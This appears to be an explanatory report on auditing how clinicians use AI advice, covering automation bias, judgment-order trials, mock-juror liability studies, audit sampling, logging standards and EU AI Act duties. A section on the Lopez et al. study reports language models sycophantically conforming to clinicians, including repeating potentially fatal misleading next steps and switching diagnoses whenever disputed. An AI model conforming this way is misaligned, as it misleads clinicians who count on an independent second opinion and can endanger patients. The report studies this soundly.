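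The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. These were about 5% of the answers that had disagreed with the AI, and changing them raised agreement from roughly 88.4% to 89%. If the other group would also have agreed with the AI 88.4% of the time without seeing its advice, then by the formula used for Cedars-Sinai, the advice converted (0.91 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884), or 22%, of their disagreements to agreement. Showing the advice at once would then have converted about four times as many disagreements as showing it afterwards. This estimate depends on a two-point difference between small groups, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

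### Protection from the AI and attachment to one's own answer

A clinician who has already answered may resist the AI's advice because she has examined the evidence without its influence, or because she has become attached to her answer. Fogliato and colleagues explain this attachment by noting that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and that reopening a finished task takes effort. Fogliato and colleagues also cite a study by Kirkebøen and colleagues in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though the reversal had improved the result.

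The same reluctance to change helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right. On the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, these were the shares of correct final answers:

| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 96% | 94% |
| **AI wrong** | 62% | 66% |

Answering first led to four more correct answers per 100 when the AI was wrong and two fewer per 100 when it was right. These differences are no larger than the uncertainty in the figures. If they are real, they would balance out for an AI that is correct two-thirds of the time. This AI was correct on about 94% of all findings, so answering first would have made the radiologists slightly less accurate overall.

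The radiologists who answered first left a lot of good advice unused. After seeing the AI's advice, they still reported an average of about 94 findings each that it had not flagged. By the majority standard, only about 16 such findings were present, so at least 78 of the 94 were false alarms. The whole group withdrew only 18 of the roughly 770 unflagged findings they had first reported. But attachment to a recorded answer cannot explain most of this, because the radiologists who saw the AI's advice from the start also reported about 82 unflagged findings each. The majority may also be wrong about some of these findings, since the researchers deliberately chose images on which radiologists disagreed.

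Answering first may also make clinicians less likely to seek a second opinion when they disagree with the AI. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% of cases for those who had answered first. These rates varied widely between individuals, and some never asked for a second opinion.

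Earlier experiments with non-experts gave mixed results, according to Fogliato and colleagues. Answering first slightly improved performance in one, made no difference in another, and reduced reliance on wrong advice in a third.

### Physicians who consulted a language model before or after answering

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if physicians judge a case before or after seeing AI advice. The 70 participants were American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

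The researchers randomly assigned each online session of up to five physicians to one of two orders. In one, the physician pasted the case into a customized version of GPT-4 and saw its assessment before answering. In the other, she first answered using her usual resources, such as Google or a medical reference site. She then pasted in the case and her answers, read the model's assessment, and revised or kept her answers. In both groups, the model could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with hers, with a critique of each.

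| | Physicians | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own answer, before the AI** | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| **The same physicians, after the AI** | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| **AI's assessment first** | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| **AI alone** | – | 30 | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently because it uses the median. The three-point advantage for seeing the AI first could be due to chance, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, which is unlikely to be chance, but this was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than a main result.

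Physicians who answered first revised their answers more readily than the veterinary radiologists had. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of the physicians never discussed a case with the model, but all 14 changed something after reading its assessment.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. The radiologists saw percentages, while the physicians read reasons and criticism of their own answers. Adding a diagnosis to a list is also easier than admitting that a reported finding is not there. Everett and colleagues also required physicians to decide explicitly whether to revise or keep their answers. Attachment to a first answer may therefore depend heavily on how the software presents the advice and what the clinician has to do next.

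Recording a first judgment added little time. Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they saw the AI's advice first, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. In the veterinary study, both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

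### When the model has read the clinician's answer

The trial also found that the model's advice was not reliably independent of the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues had told the model to complete its own analysis before considering those answers. To see whether it had, they compared 29 of the model's assessments from each group with the physicians' first answers to the same cases. The model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 1 of 29 comparisons when it had received only the case, and in 14 of 29 when it had also received the physician's answers.

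In a larger study, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found the same drift in newer models. They tested 21 variants of eight language models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each variant analysed every case 20 times under each of three conditions: the case alone, the case with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and the case with misleading reasoning. To create the misleading version, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

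After reading the expert's reasoning, the models repeated at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 93.5% of analyses, up from 65.8% without it. They also listed the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from copying, because the list they had just read included the correct diagnosis.

The misleading reasoning made the models list the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while that of one Gemini 3 Pro variant hardly changed. Clinicians had rated some of the misleading next steps as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of these at least once in its 20 attempts.

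A second opinion is useful because it can be right when the first is wrong, which is less likely if it copies the first. Suppose a doctor is 60% sure of a diagnosis. A model that sees only the case names the same diagnosis in 80% of cases where she is right and 20% of cases where she is wrong. If the model agrees with her, the likelihood ratio is 4, and her confidence should rise to 86%.

If the model reads her diagnosis first and copies it half the time, it will agree with her in 90% of cases where she is right and 60% of those where she is wrong. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, so its agreement should raise her confidence only to 69%. If Dr. Adeyemi's tool had read her plan before recommending ceftriaxone, its agreement should have raised her confidence less for the same reason.

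This model's disagreement is as informative as before, because it disagrees only when it has done its own analysis. But it now disagrees with 40% of her wrong diagnoses instead of 80%.

An auditor can apply the same reasoning when a model changes its diagnosis after a doctor disputes it. Lopez and colleagues used simulated clinicians, who argued for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when the model was right. GPT-4o switched in 100% of the first kind of dispute and 97% of the second, a likelihood ratio of 1.03, so its switching is almost no evidence that the doctor is right. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting switched in about 26% and 6%, a ratio of about 4. A switch by GPT-5 is therefore stronger evidence, but it usually kept its wrong diagnosis when the doctor was right.

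A hospital can avoid this problem by running the model on the case and storing its output before the model receives the clinician's answer. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that tend to conform. The clinician can still record her judgment before she sees the stored output, so neither influences the other. A tool such as Penda's AI Consult has to read the clinician's plan to comment on it, but the hospital could request a separate assessment first and treat only that one as independent.

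If the model must see the clinician's reasoning, she can at least tell it how unsure she is. In tests on three models, telling the model that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning largely restored the accuracy lost to misleading input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Hospitals would have to repeat such tests on the models they use, because the 21 model variants differed so much.

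### Separating the effect of recording from the effect of advice

*Who Goes First?* and the physician trial, like the Craiova study, had no group that took a second look without AI. The trial's rise from 75% to 82% may therefore be partly due to the second look. A before-and-after comparison also cannot show how the physicians would have used the advice if they had not been asked to answer first.

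An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning clinicians to four groups. The invented figures below show the share of correct final answers in each group. The groups without advice do equally well in both columns because the cases are equally difficult.

| Group | Cases with right advice | Cases with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **One answer, no advice** | 70% | 70% |
| **First answer, then a second look without advice** | 73% | 73% |
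| **First answer, then advice** | 80% | 62% |
| **Advice at once** | 84% | 50% |

Suppose 70% of first answers are also correct. A simple before-and-after comparison in the third group would put the gain from correct advice at 10 points. But the second group gained 3 points by looking again, so the advice added only about 7. Clinicians who saw correct advice immediately did 14 points better than those with no advice, so recording a first answer halved the benefit of correct advice. It also reduced the harm from wrong advice from 20 points to 11.

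The first answers also need checking, because clinicians may put less effort into them if they expect help, or more if they know an auditor will read them. If first answers in the third group are less accurate than the single answers in the first group, they are a poor guide to what clinicians would do without AI.

In a clinic, doctors may be unwilling to withhold AI advice for some patients. They could instead record a first answer, look at the case again, record a second answer and only then see the advice. This would measure the effect of looking again while still using the AI for every patient, though answering twice might make doctors even more attached to their answer.

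A hospital can also randomly choose which clinicians must record a first judgment, and compare their final orders with those of the others. If orders match the advice in 78% of cases with this step and 85% without it, the step has lowered agreement by seven percentage points, and an auditor who studied only the first group would underestimate how often clinicians normally agree with the tool. Assigning the step by clinician is better than assigning it by patient, because a doctor who gets used to forming a first judgment may do so silently even when the software does not require it.

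To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 82% and 85% correct in such a comparison, a hospital would need about 2,400 decisions in each group, and more if decisions by the same clinician tend to resemble each other. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, recommends a more efficient design in AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care. The same radiologists read the same cases under each arrangement, so differences between people and cases do not distort the comparison. He acknowledges that these studies take a lot of time and money.

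### How mock jurors judged radiologists who disagreed with AI

A recorded first judgment can also matter in court. Bernstein and colleagues studied this by asking members of the public to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases.

Their first study appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes its two cases, in which a radiologist missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people judged one case and 682 the other. Within each case, people were randomly assigned to one of five versions, four of which involved AI.

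In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, published in November, Bettelheim (2026) returned to what appears to be the same study. When the AI had found what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the chest case. According to Medicine@Brown (2025), only half sided with the patient in the brain case when the AI had missed the bleed too. That fell to a third when the researchers told jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong. If the five groups were equal in size, each percentage in the brain case is based on only about 130 people.

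Bernstein, Michael Bruno and colleagues then tested whether the order of reading matters, in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 282 adults to read one of two versions of the brain case. In both, the AI flagged a scan, the radiologist reported no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible brain damage.

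| Version | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **The radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it** | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| **The radiologist read it without AI and then again with the AI's result** | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The difference is about 22 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a difference of about 11 to 33 points. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* states that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the figure calculated from the counts is 41%.

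The experiment did not establish why jurors were more lenient after two readings. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. That explanation is odd here, because the radiologist had overruled the AI. Jurors may have thought that two readings showed more care. The versions differed both in the number of readings and in whether the first came before the AI's result, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the AI's result on display both times, could separate the two effects.

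These participants read a short description online and did not hear witnesses, lawyers or one another's opinions. The results show how the public may react to a disagreement with AI, but not how often real patients would win such cases.

### How a stored disagreement could affect a clinician

Some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the patient's images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a record of a disagreement can last even if the hospital never runs an audit. If the radiologist's first reading is missing from that record, a jury may see only that the AI flagged a bleed and the radiologist reported none. A time-stamped first reading could show that she had examined the scan independently.

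Whether that would help her depends on what happened next. The table shows three possible records for a stroke patient and the evidence from these experiments.

| First reading | AI | Final report | Truth | Evidence from mock jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No bleed** | Bleed | No bleed | Bleed | More lenient than after a single reading |
| **Bleed** | No bleed | No bleed | Bleed | Not tested |
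| **No bleed** | Bleed | Bleed | No bleed | Not tested |

Jurors in the 2026 experiment judged the case in the first row. The researchers told them about the earlier reading, so even for this case, the protective effect of a stored log is an inference.

In the second row, the record could count against the radiologist by showing that she first found the bleed and then changed her answer. Without the first reading, a jury would see only that she and the AI had both missed the bleed. Jurors in the 2025 study treated that more leniently than missing a bleed the AI had caught. In the third row, the patient might go without a drug he needed, and the record would show that the radiologist had first read the scan correctly. Doctors who usually stand by their own readings may therefore welcome a first-judgment step, while those who often defer to the AI have a reason to dislike it.

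Fear of blame could also change the decision itself, as it may have done for some radiologists who accepted Vara MG's warnings. Defensive deference is following advice one doubts in order to avoid blame. It resembles defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra tests or refer patients elsewhere to reduce their legal risk. In *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026), Grayson Baird, a researcher on the juror studies, warns that radiologists face growing pressure not to disagree with AI. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worried about unnecessary scans, which raise costs and make patients anxious.

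The juror studies make defensive deference plausible, but they did not observe any doctors. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), Mansi and Riedl interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary AI tool that recommended drug doses. The physicians worried that they or their colleagues would default to its recommendations in a busy hospital, and were unsure how their notes on AI advice might affect a legal case. Mansi and Riedl also cite research showing that doctors often misjudge their legal risk but still change their practice to reduce it. So a doctor may defer defensively even when the actual risk of a lawsuit is small.

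Some evidence suggests that following AI advice is legally safer. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes earlier experiments by Tobia and colleagues, who found potential jurors surprisingly favourable to using AI in precision medicine. Lawmakers or courts could weaken the incentive to defer to AI. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws that protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Lawyers could also tell jurors how often the AI is wrong, since this information made the mock jurors less likely to blame the radiologist.

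In an interaction log, defensive deference could look the same as Dr. Evans's unthinking switch to ceftriaxone. Asking clinicians for a probability before and after the advice might distinguish the two. If a radiologist puts the chance of a bleed at 3% before the AI's warning and 4% after it, but still reports a possible bleed, the warning has changed her decision far more than her belief. She may have a good reason, since even a small chance of a bleed can justify another scan. But if she does not order scans for other patients at 4% when the AI has flagged nothing, fear of blame becomes a more likely explanation.

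A clinician might also adjust the numbers to protect herself, or enter a first judgment too vague for any later result to contradict. A hospital could test for this by randomly assigning first judgments to either the patient's permanent record or only a separate research file. If first judgments are vaguer, or final orders match the AI more often, when first judgments go into the permanent record, the prospect of later scrutiny has probably changed what clinicians write or do.

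## Designing an audit of clinicians' revisions

A hospital cannot ask every clinician for a first judgment and a reason before every order. To audit how its staff use AI advice, it has to choose which decisions to examine, work out what the clinician could have known at the time, and classify the decisions by rules that another auditor could apply in the same way.

### Short questions in some cases

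*Clinical artificial intelligence as a cognitive intervention* (Angioni and Di Bello, 2026) proposes a way to choose which decisions to audit, similar to monitoring drugs for side effects. Hospitals would look for "cognitive adverse events", which are changes in a clinician's decision-making that AI helped cause and that make a poor decision more likely, even if the AI's output was correct.

In one example, a patient has unusual chest pain, indigestion and mild breathlessness. The clinician first considers reflux, anxiety and a heart problem. She then reads a fluent AI answer about reflux and anxiety, and puts off the electrocardiogram. The heart problem is still on her list, but it no longer affects what she does.

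To detect such changes, the software would briefly hold back the AI's output and ask the clinician a short question, such as what her leading diagnosis is, which dangerous diagnosis she must not miss, how confident she is or what she intends to do. It would then show the output, and an auditor could compare her diagnoses before and after she saw it. Clinicians could skip the question immediately by giving a reason, and the question would never delay urgent care.

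The question would appear in high-risk cases and in a random sample of routine ones. An auditor is most likely to find serious problems in the high-risk cases, but needs the random sample to estimate how common those problems are overall. This works provided clinicians answer the question. Suppose they skip it 30% of the time, mostly when they are busy. If inappropriate deference occurs in 4% of answered cases and 10% of unanswered ones, the true rate is 5.8%, but the auditor would measure only 4%.

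Angioni and Di Bello describe their work as conceptual and say that their indicators are not validated standards. Besides familiar measures such as the rate of verification, they suggest a "Rare-but-Dangerous Retention Rate", which would track whether clinicians still consider dangerous diagnoses after exposure to the AI. A low rate could be a bad sign, but it could also mean that clinicians had ruled out those diagnoses with good tests. They also acknowledge that the question could produce ritual answers or change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

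### Reviewing the advice that clinicians accepted

An audit that reviews only overrides will miss cases where clinicians wrongly defer to AI advice. At Penda Health, a review of rejected advice would have found none of the harmful recommendations that reached the final notes. Angioni and Di Bello therefore want hospitals to also review high-risk cases where the clinician did not override the advice, especially when the advice was fluent and assertive or agreed with what the clinician already thought.

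Most hospitals would have too many non-overrides to review them all. The invented figures below show how one could sample them.

| | Non-overrides in a month | Reviewed | Inappropriate deference found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High-risk** | 2,000 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 200 |
| **Routine** | 8,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 160 |
| **All** | 10,000 | 400 | 24 | 360 |

The reviewers found inappropriate deference in 24 of 400 cases, or 6%. This overstates the rate for the whole hospital because half of the sample came from the high-risk group, which contains only a fifth of the cases. Weighting the groups by size gives an estimate of 360 in 10,000, or 3.6%. The estimate is imprecise because the reviewers found only four such cases among the 200 routine ones they sampled. The true rate in routine cases could be anything from about 0.5% to 5%, or between 40 and 400 cases a month.

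The hospital should draw its sample from all cases where the clinician did not override the advice, including those where her initial decision already matched it. She may have stopped looking for other explanations once she saw the match.

### What the clinician could have known

Once the auditor has chosen a decision, she needs a timeline of the evidence behind it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for building such timelines, developed to audit AI systems. The researchers replayed 300 cases from a Chinese cardiology department, an American database of hospital records and a public collection of written cases. At each step, the AI had to choose tests and treatments using only the evidence released so far.

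For the Chinese records, the method works as follows.

1. A language model splits the written account of the hospital stay into single events. Each event has an exact quotation from the record and the day on which the information became knowable.
2. If the day is uncertain, the event goes on the latest plausible day. A dating mistake will then usually withhold information from the AI instead of revealing the future.
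3. Each day with new results becomes a decision point. The AI receives that day's results but does not see what the clinicians did next.
4. The clinicians' own assessments, plans and diagnoses stay hidden throughout.

The replays support judging the steps of a decision separately from its result. Among the runs on the Chinese records that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, physicians judged that 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm.

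To use the method on clinicians, an auditor would have to record times in minutes instead of days. If a doctor signs an order at 9 a.m. and a laboratory result arrives at 5 p.m., then on a daily timeline she would appear to have known the result when she signed. The timeline would have to include when each result became visible on the ward.

Chen and colleagues gave their AI systems all the evidence released by each decision point, but a clinician may never open some of the evidence available to her. Her timeline therefore needs to record both when each item became available and when she opened it. It also needs to include the AI's advice and her own assessments, which the auditor wants to compare. Bedside findings may be missing unless someone asks her about them.

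If an item's arrival time is uncertain, releasing it at the latest plausible time can be unfair to the clinician. If she acted on a result that arrived earlier than the timeline assumes, the auditor will conclude that she had no grounds for her decision. It is better to classify the decision twice, once using the earliest plausible time and once using the latest. If the two classifications differ, the timing is too uncertain to support either.

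Hindsight can also make a review unfair. The reviewers in the study knew each patient's final diagnosis, which helped them notice missed risks. An AI model also scored the decisions. To limit hindsight bias, its instructions required it to use only the evidence available at the time, accept reasonable alternatives, excuse a missed diagnosis that the evidence did not yet support, and call a decision harmful only if it could credibly have hurt that patient. In an audit of clinicians, reviewers could go further by recording their verdicts before they learn the outcome.

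Reviewers will still disagree. In a pilot, ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the potential harm of the same 50 AI errors. Their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the main study, Chen and colleagues had three people rate each decision independently and asked a senior physician to settle wide disagreements. The AI model rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians, so it was not an adequate substitute for them. A hospital could use such a model to select cases for review, but people should judge whether each decision was unsafe.

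### Six questions and four verdicts

With the timeline complete, an auditor can classify a change that followed AI advice by asking six questions.

1. Was the advice on the clinician's screen before she signed? If not, it cannot explain the change, and the case leaves the audit.
2. Did her decision change, or only her confidence? If only her confidence rose, the verdict is **uncertainty reduction**, and the tool's record with similar patients helps to show whether the rise was warranted. If her decision moved away from the advice, she did not defer, and the auditor should review the case as an override.
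3. Did new results arrive between her provisional judgment and her signature? If she saw them, they may explain the change, as the culture result did for Dr. Costa.
4. Did she open evidence that was relevant to the choice? This includes pages she read before the advice, as Dr. Dahl did.
5. Did the evidence she saw support the change? If so, the verdict is **justified revision**.
6. If not, was the change within the tool's known reliability for such patients? If it was, and nothing in the available record spoke against it, the verdict is also **justified revision**. Otherwise it is **inappropriate deference**. If nobody has tested the tool on such patients, the answer is no.

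If a clinician never opened a piece of evidence, auditors can count it against her change of decision but not in favour of it, because she would otherwise get credit for being lucky.

The fourth verdict is **cannot be determined**. The auditor should use it whenever a missing fact could change the result, for example if nobody recorded a provisional judgment. Access logs miss some checks, so before reaching a verdict of inappropriate deference, the auditor should also ask the clinician what else they consulted.

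### A discharge from the emergency department

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and Dr. Farah has to decide whether he can go home. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, but it can take hours to show up in the blood. The department therefore requires two normal troponin results, from samples taken at least two hours apart, before discharging a patient like this.

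| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **12:40** | Dr. Farah opens a normal electrocardiogram and a normal first troponin result, from a sample taken 40 minutes after the pain began |
| **12:48** | She enters: "Possible heart attack, 30%. Keep until second troponin." |
| **12:50** | The AI tool displays: "Reflux likely. Low cardiac risk. Suitable for discharge." |
| **13:01** | The laboratory finishes the second troponin test, which is normal |
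| **13:02** | She opens the results page |
| **13:05** | She signs the discharge and puts the chance of a heart attack at 5% |
| **13:10** | The second troponin result appears in the patient's record |

The auditor can answer all six questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| **Was the advice displayed?** | Yes, at 12:50 |
| **What changed?** | The decision, from keeping the patient to discharging him, as the tool advised |
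| **Did new results arrive?** | Not in the record before she signed |
| **Did she open relevant evidence?** | Yes, the electrocardiogram and the first troponin result |
| **Did it support the change?** | No, because the first sample was too early to rule out a heart attack |
| **Was the change within the tool's known reliability?** | No. In the hospital's tests, 4% of patients who received this advice after one early troponin result were having a heart attack. The department accepts at most 1% |

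Dr. Farah says she had no other information, so the verdict is inappropriate deference. Her final estimate of 5% was close to the tool's record, but that record did not support discharge at that level of risk, so she was wrong to follow the advice. The normal second result shows that the patient was probably safe, but it cannot justify her decision because she had not seen it.

Now suppose the record shows only that the second result became visible sometime between 13:01 and 13:10. If it appeared at 13:01, Dr. Farah saw it a minute later and her revision was justified. If it appeared at 13:10, she deferred inappropriately. The verdict is therefore "cannot be determined", although an auditor who used only the latest plausible time would have concluded that she deferred inappropriately.

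A missing first judgment would have the same effect, since Dr. Farah might have planned to send the patient home all along.

An audit report has to include the undetermined cases. Suppose reviewers examine 200 revisions, find 4 cases of inappropriate deference and cannot classify another 50. The true rate in the sample could be from 2%, if none of the 50 were inappropriate, to 27%, if all of them were. If the auditor drops the 50, she gets 4 out of 150, or 2.7%, which is right only if inappropriate deference was equally common among the 50. It may have been more common, since busy clinicians probably leave less detailed records and may also check the AI's advice less.

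### Most flagged revisions may be false alarms

A hospital might program its software to answer as many of these questions as it can and flag revisions that look like inappropriate deference. Suppose 5% of revisions really are inappropriate, and the software's rule has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. This is what would happen to 1,000 revisions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
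|---|---|---|---|
| **Inappropriate deference** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Other revisions** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged revisions, 40 (30%) are true cases. The rule is fairly accurate, but appropriate revisions are so much more common that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the true cases.

A second check would help if it made different mistakes. If a reviewer with the same accuracy examined the 135 flagged revisions, she would confirm 32 of the true cases and about 10 of the false alarms, so about 77% of the confirmed cases would be real. But the two checks together would miss 18 of the original 50 true cases. If the reviewer relied on the same incomplete log as the software, she would repeat many of its mistakes, and the improvement would be smaller.

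The hospital can use the flags to estimate how common inappropriate deference is, even if it can't trust each one. The rule flagged 13.5% of revisions, and the correction for imperfect logs gives

(0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05,

or 5%. This estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the rule really leaves 88% of the other revisions alone instead of 90%, the same number of flags implies that only about 2% of revisions were inappropriate.

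To measure the rule's sensitivity and specificity, the hospital needs cases for which it knows the right verdict. It could have clinicians work through simulated cases with planted errors and see which decisions the rule flags. It could also compare the flags with a panel's verdicts on real cases, but if the panel members agree as little as the raters in Chen and colleagues' pilot, the result will depend on who sits on the panel.

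### What current health-record standards capture

*CDS Hooks* is a standard for connecting health-record systems to outside decision-support services, developed by the health-data standards organization HL7. When a clinician starts a task such as prescribing, the record system contacts the service, which can return advice on a "card". The record system can later report what the clinician did with the card.

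That report allows only two outcomes, "accepted" and "overridden". It must include the time and, for an accepted card, the suggestion the clinician took. A reason for overriding is optional. Dr. Brandt had checked the creatinine value and Dr. Evans had checked nothing, but if both had clicked to accept ceftriaxone, their reports would differ only in the time and the identification codes.

If a clinician does not interact with the card, the record system sends no report. A missing report could mean that she never noticed the card, that she read it and disagreed, or that she followed it by typing the order herself. HL7 allows some cards to open a linked application automatically, in which case the clinician may not see the card. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a clinician saw a card just because the service sent it. The draft of the next version, HL7's *CDSHooks Feedback*, keeps the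 same two outcomes and the optional reason.

Clinicians' reasons for overriding a tool could improve its later advice as well as the audit. Chen and colleagues had AI systems continue a case after making a mistake. The systems fixed the original error by the next decision point in 24.8% of cases when told only that their decision had not been accepted, and in 73.6% when given an explanation of the error and a correction. But a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem followed 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the rejections without explanation. If a tool gives new advice after a clinician corrects it, the log should treat that advice as a separate exposure.

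HL7 also publishes FHIR, a standard format for health data that includes two useful kinds of record, AuditEvent and Provenance. HL7 defines an AuditEvent as a record of an event relevant to purposes such as operations, privacy, security and performance analysis. *Provenance vs Audit it is not* (2016), a blog post, explains that every access to data should produce an AuditEvent, while a Provenance record belongs to a piece of data. AuditEvents could show that Dr. Farah opened the results page at 13:02. A Provenance record could link her discharge order to the AI output, if the hospital's software created that link.

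Neither would show why she signed the order. AuditEvents can also be hard to count, because a draft of HL7's standard says that every application, process and service involved in an event should record it. A single page view could therefore create several entries, and an auditor who counted each as a separate check would overestimate how carefully clinicians worked.

### Recording the system and recording the clinician

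Software can log its own decisions in far more detail than a hospital can log a clinician's. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an AI system that stores the probability it assigns to every option at each step. For one patient, it put the probability of a clot in the lung at 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan.

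A reviewer can also remove a test result and run the system again. When Bao and colleagues left out two blood tests for pancreatitis, the system's accuracy on patients with that disease fell by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference. Comparing the runs shows which evidence the system depended on, even if it can't explain its choice.

An auditor can't rerun Dr. Farah's decision without the AI's advice, because she would remember the patient, and a different doctor might have decided differently anyway. Even with a perfect log of the AI tool, part of the audit would therefore have to rely on other sources.

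| What the auditor needs | Where it could come from |
|---|---|
| **Display of the advice** | The tool's log, if it records what appeared on the screen |
| **Provisional judgment and confidence** | A question to the clinician before the advice |
| **Arrival of new results** | Time stamps from the laboratory and the record system |
| **Evidence opened** | AuditEvents or another access log |
| **Whether the evidence supported the change** | Clinicians who review the case |
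| **The tool's reliability for such patients** | The hospital's own tests |
| **The reason for the change** | The clinician, with a check against the other records |

For every decision, the hospital can collect the items that computers already generate. It has to ask clinicians for their judgments and reasons, so it should ask only in the sampled cases.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some, but not all, of these records. The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include most clinical AI tools, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*.

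artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the rule on logs. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks and major changes to the system, and support monitoring by the company that provides the system and the organization that uses it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article lists minimum contents, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. It has no such list for clinical advice. A provider could meet the requirement with a detailed log of its model's operation that says nothing about what the doctor first thought.

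Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it (European Commission, *Article 14*). It does not require anyone to measure how often these people follow bad advice. A hospital could train a clinician to recognize automation bias and give her a button to reject the tool's recommendation, yet have no record of why she accepted it.

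Article 26 covers organizations that use the systems. As Dennstädt and colleagues summarize it, a hospital must monitor the system's operation, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could use the audit as part of that monitoring, although Article 26 does not prescribe the six questions or any similar procedure. In a survey Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations under the Act.

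Both the provider and the hospital must keep logs for at least six months, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. Six months is long enough to audit Dr. Farah's discharge, but some audits need more time. In German breast screening, researchers plan to wait two to three years to find out which rejected warnings concerned real cancers. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not connect those cancers to the radiologists' decisions.

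These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* gives the old and new dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
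| **AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates apply to Articles 12, 14 and 26. Dennstädt and colleagues published their guidance in June 2026, shortly before the change, so its August 2026 deadline is out of date.

The requirements for medical devices could still become lighter. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit some duties where product laws already protect people at least as well. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes Articles 12 and 14 among those the Commission may limit, but not Article 26. A hospital may therefore still have to keep and monitor logs for a device whose provider has fewer duties about what to record. The hospital would be safer specifying the log fields it needs in the purchase contract.

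### Workload, privacy and punishment

The audit's largest demands are on clinicians' and reviewers' time. If each first judgment takes one minute, collecting 10,000 a month would take clinicians about 167 hours, while asking in a tenth of cases would take about 17. Having three people review 400 cases at ten minutes each would take another 200 hours. The hospital could save much of that reviewing time by having one person review each case and asking two more only if the first verdict is inappropriate deference or the evidence is unclear. A random sample of the other verdicts should also get a second review, because otherwise nobody will notice the cases the first reviewer missed.

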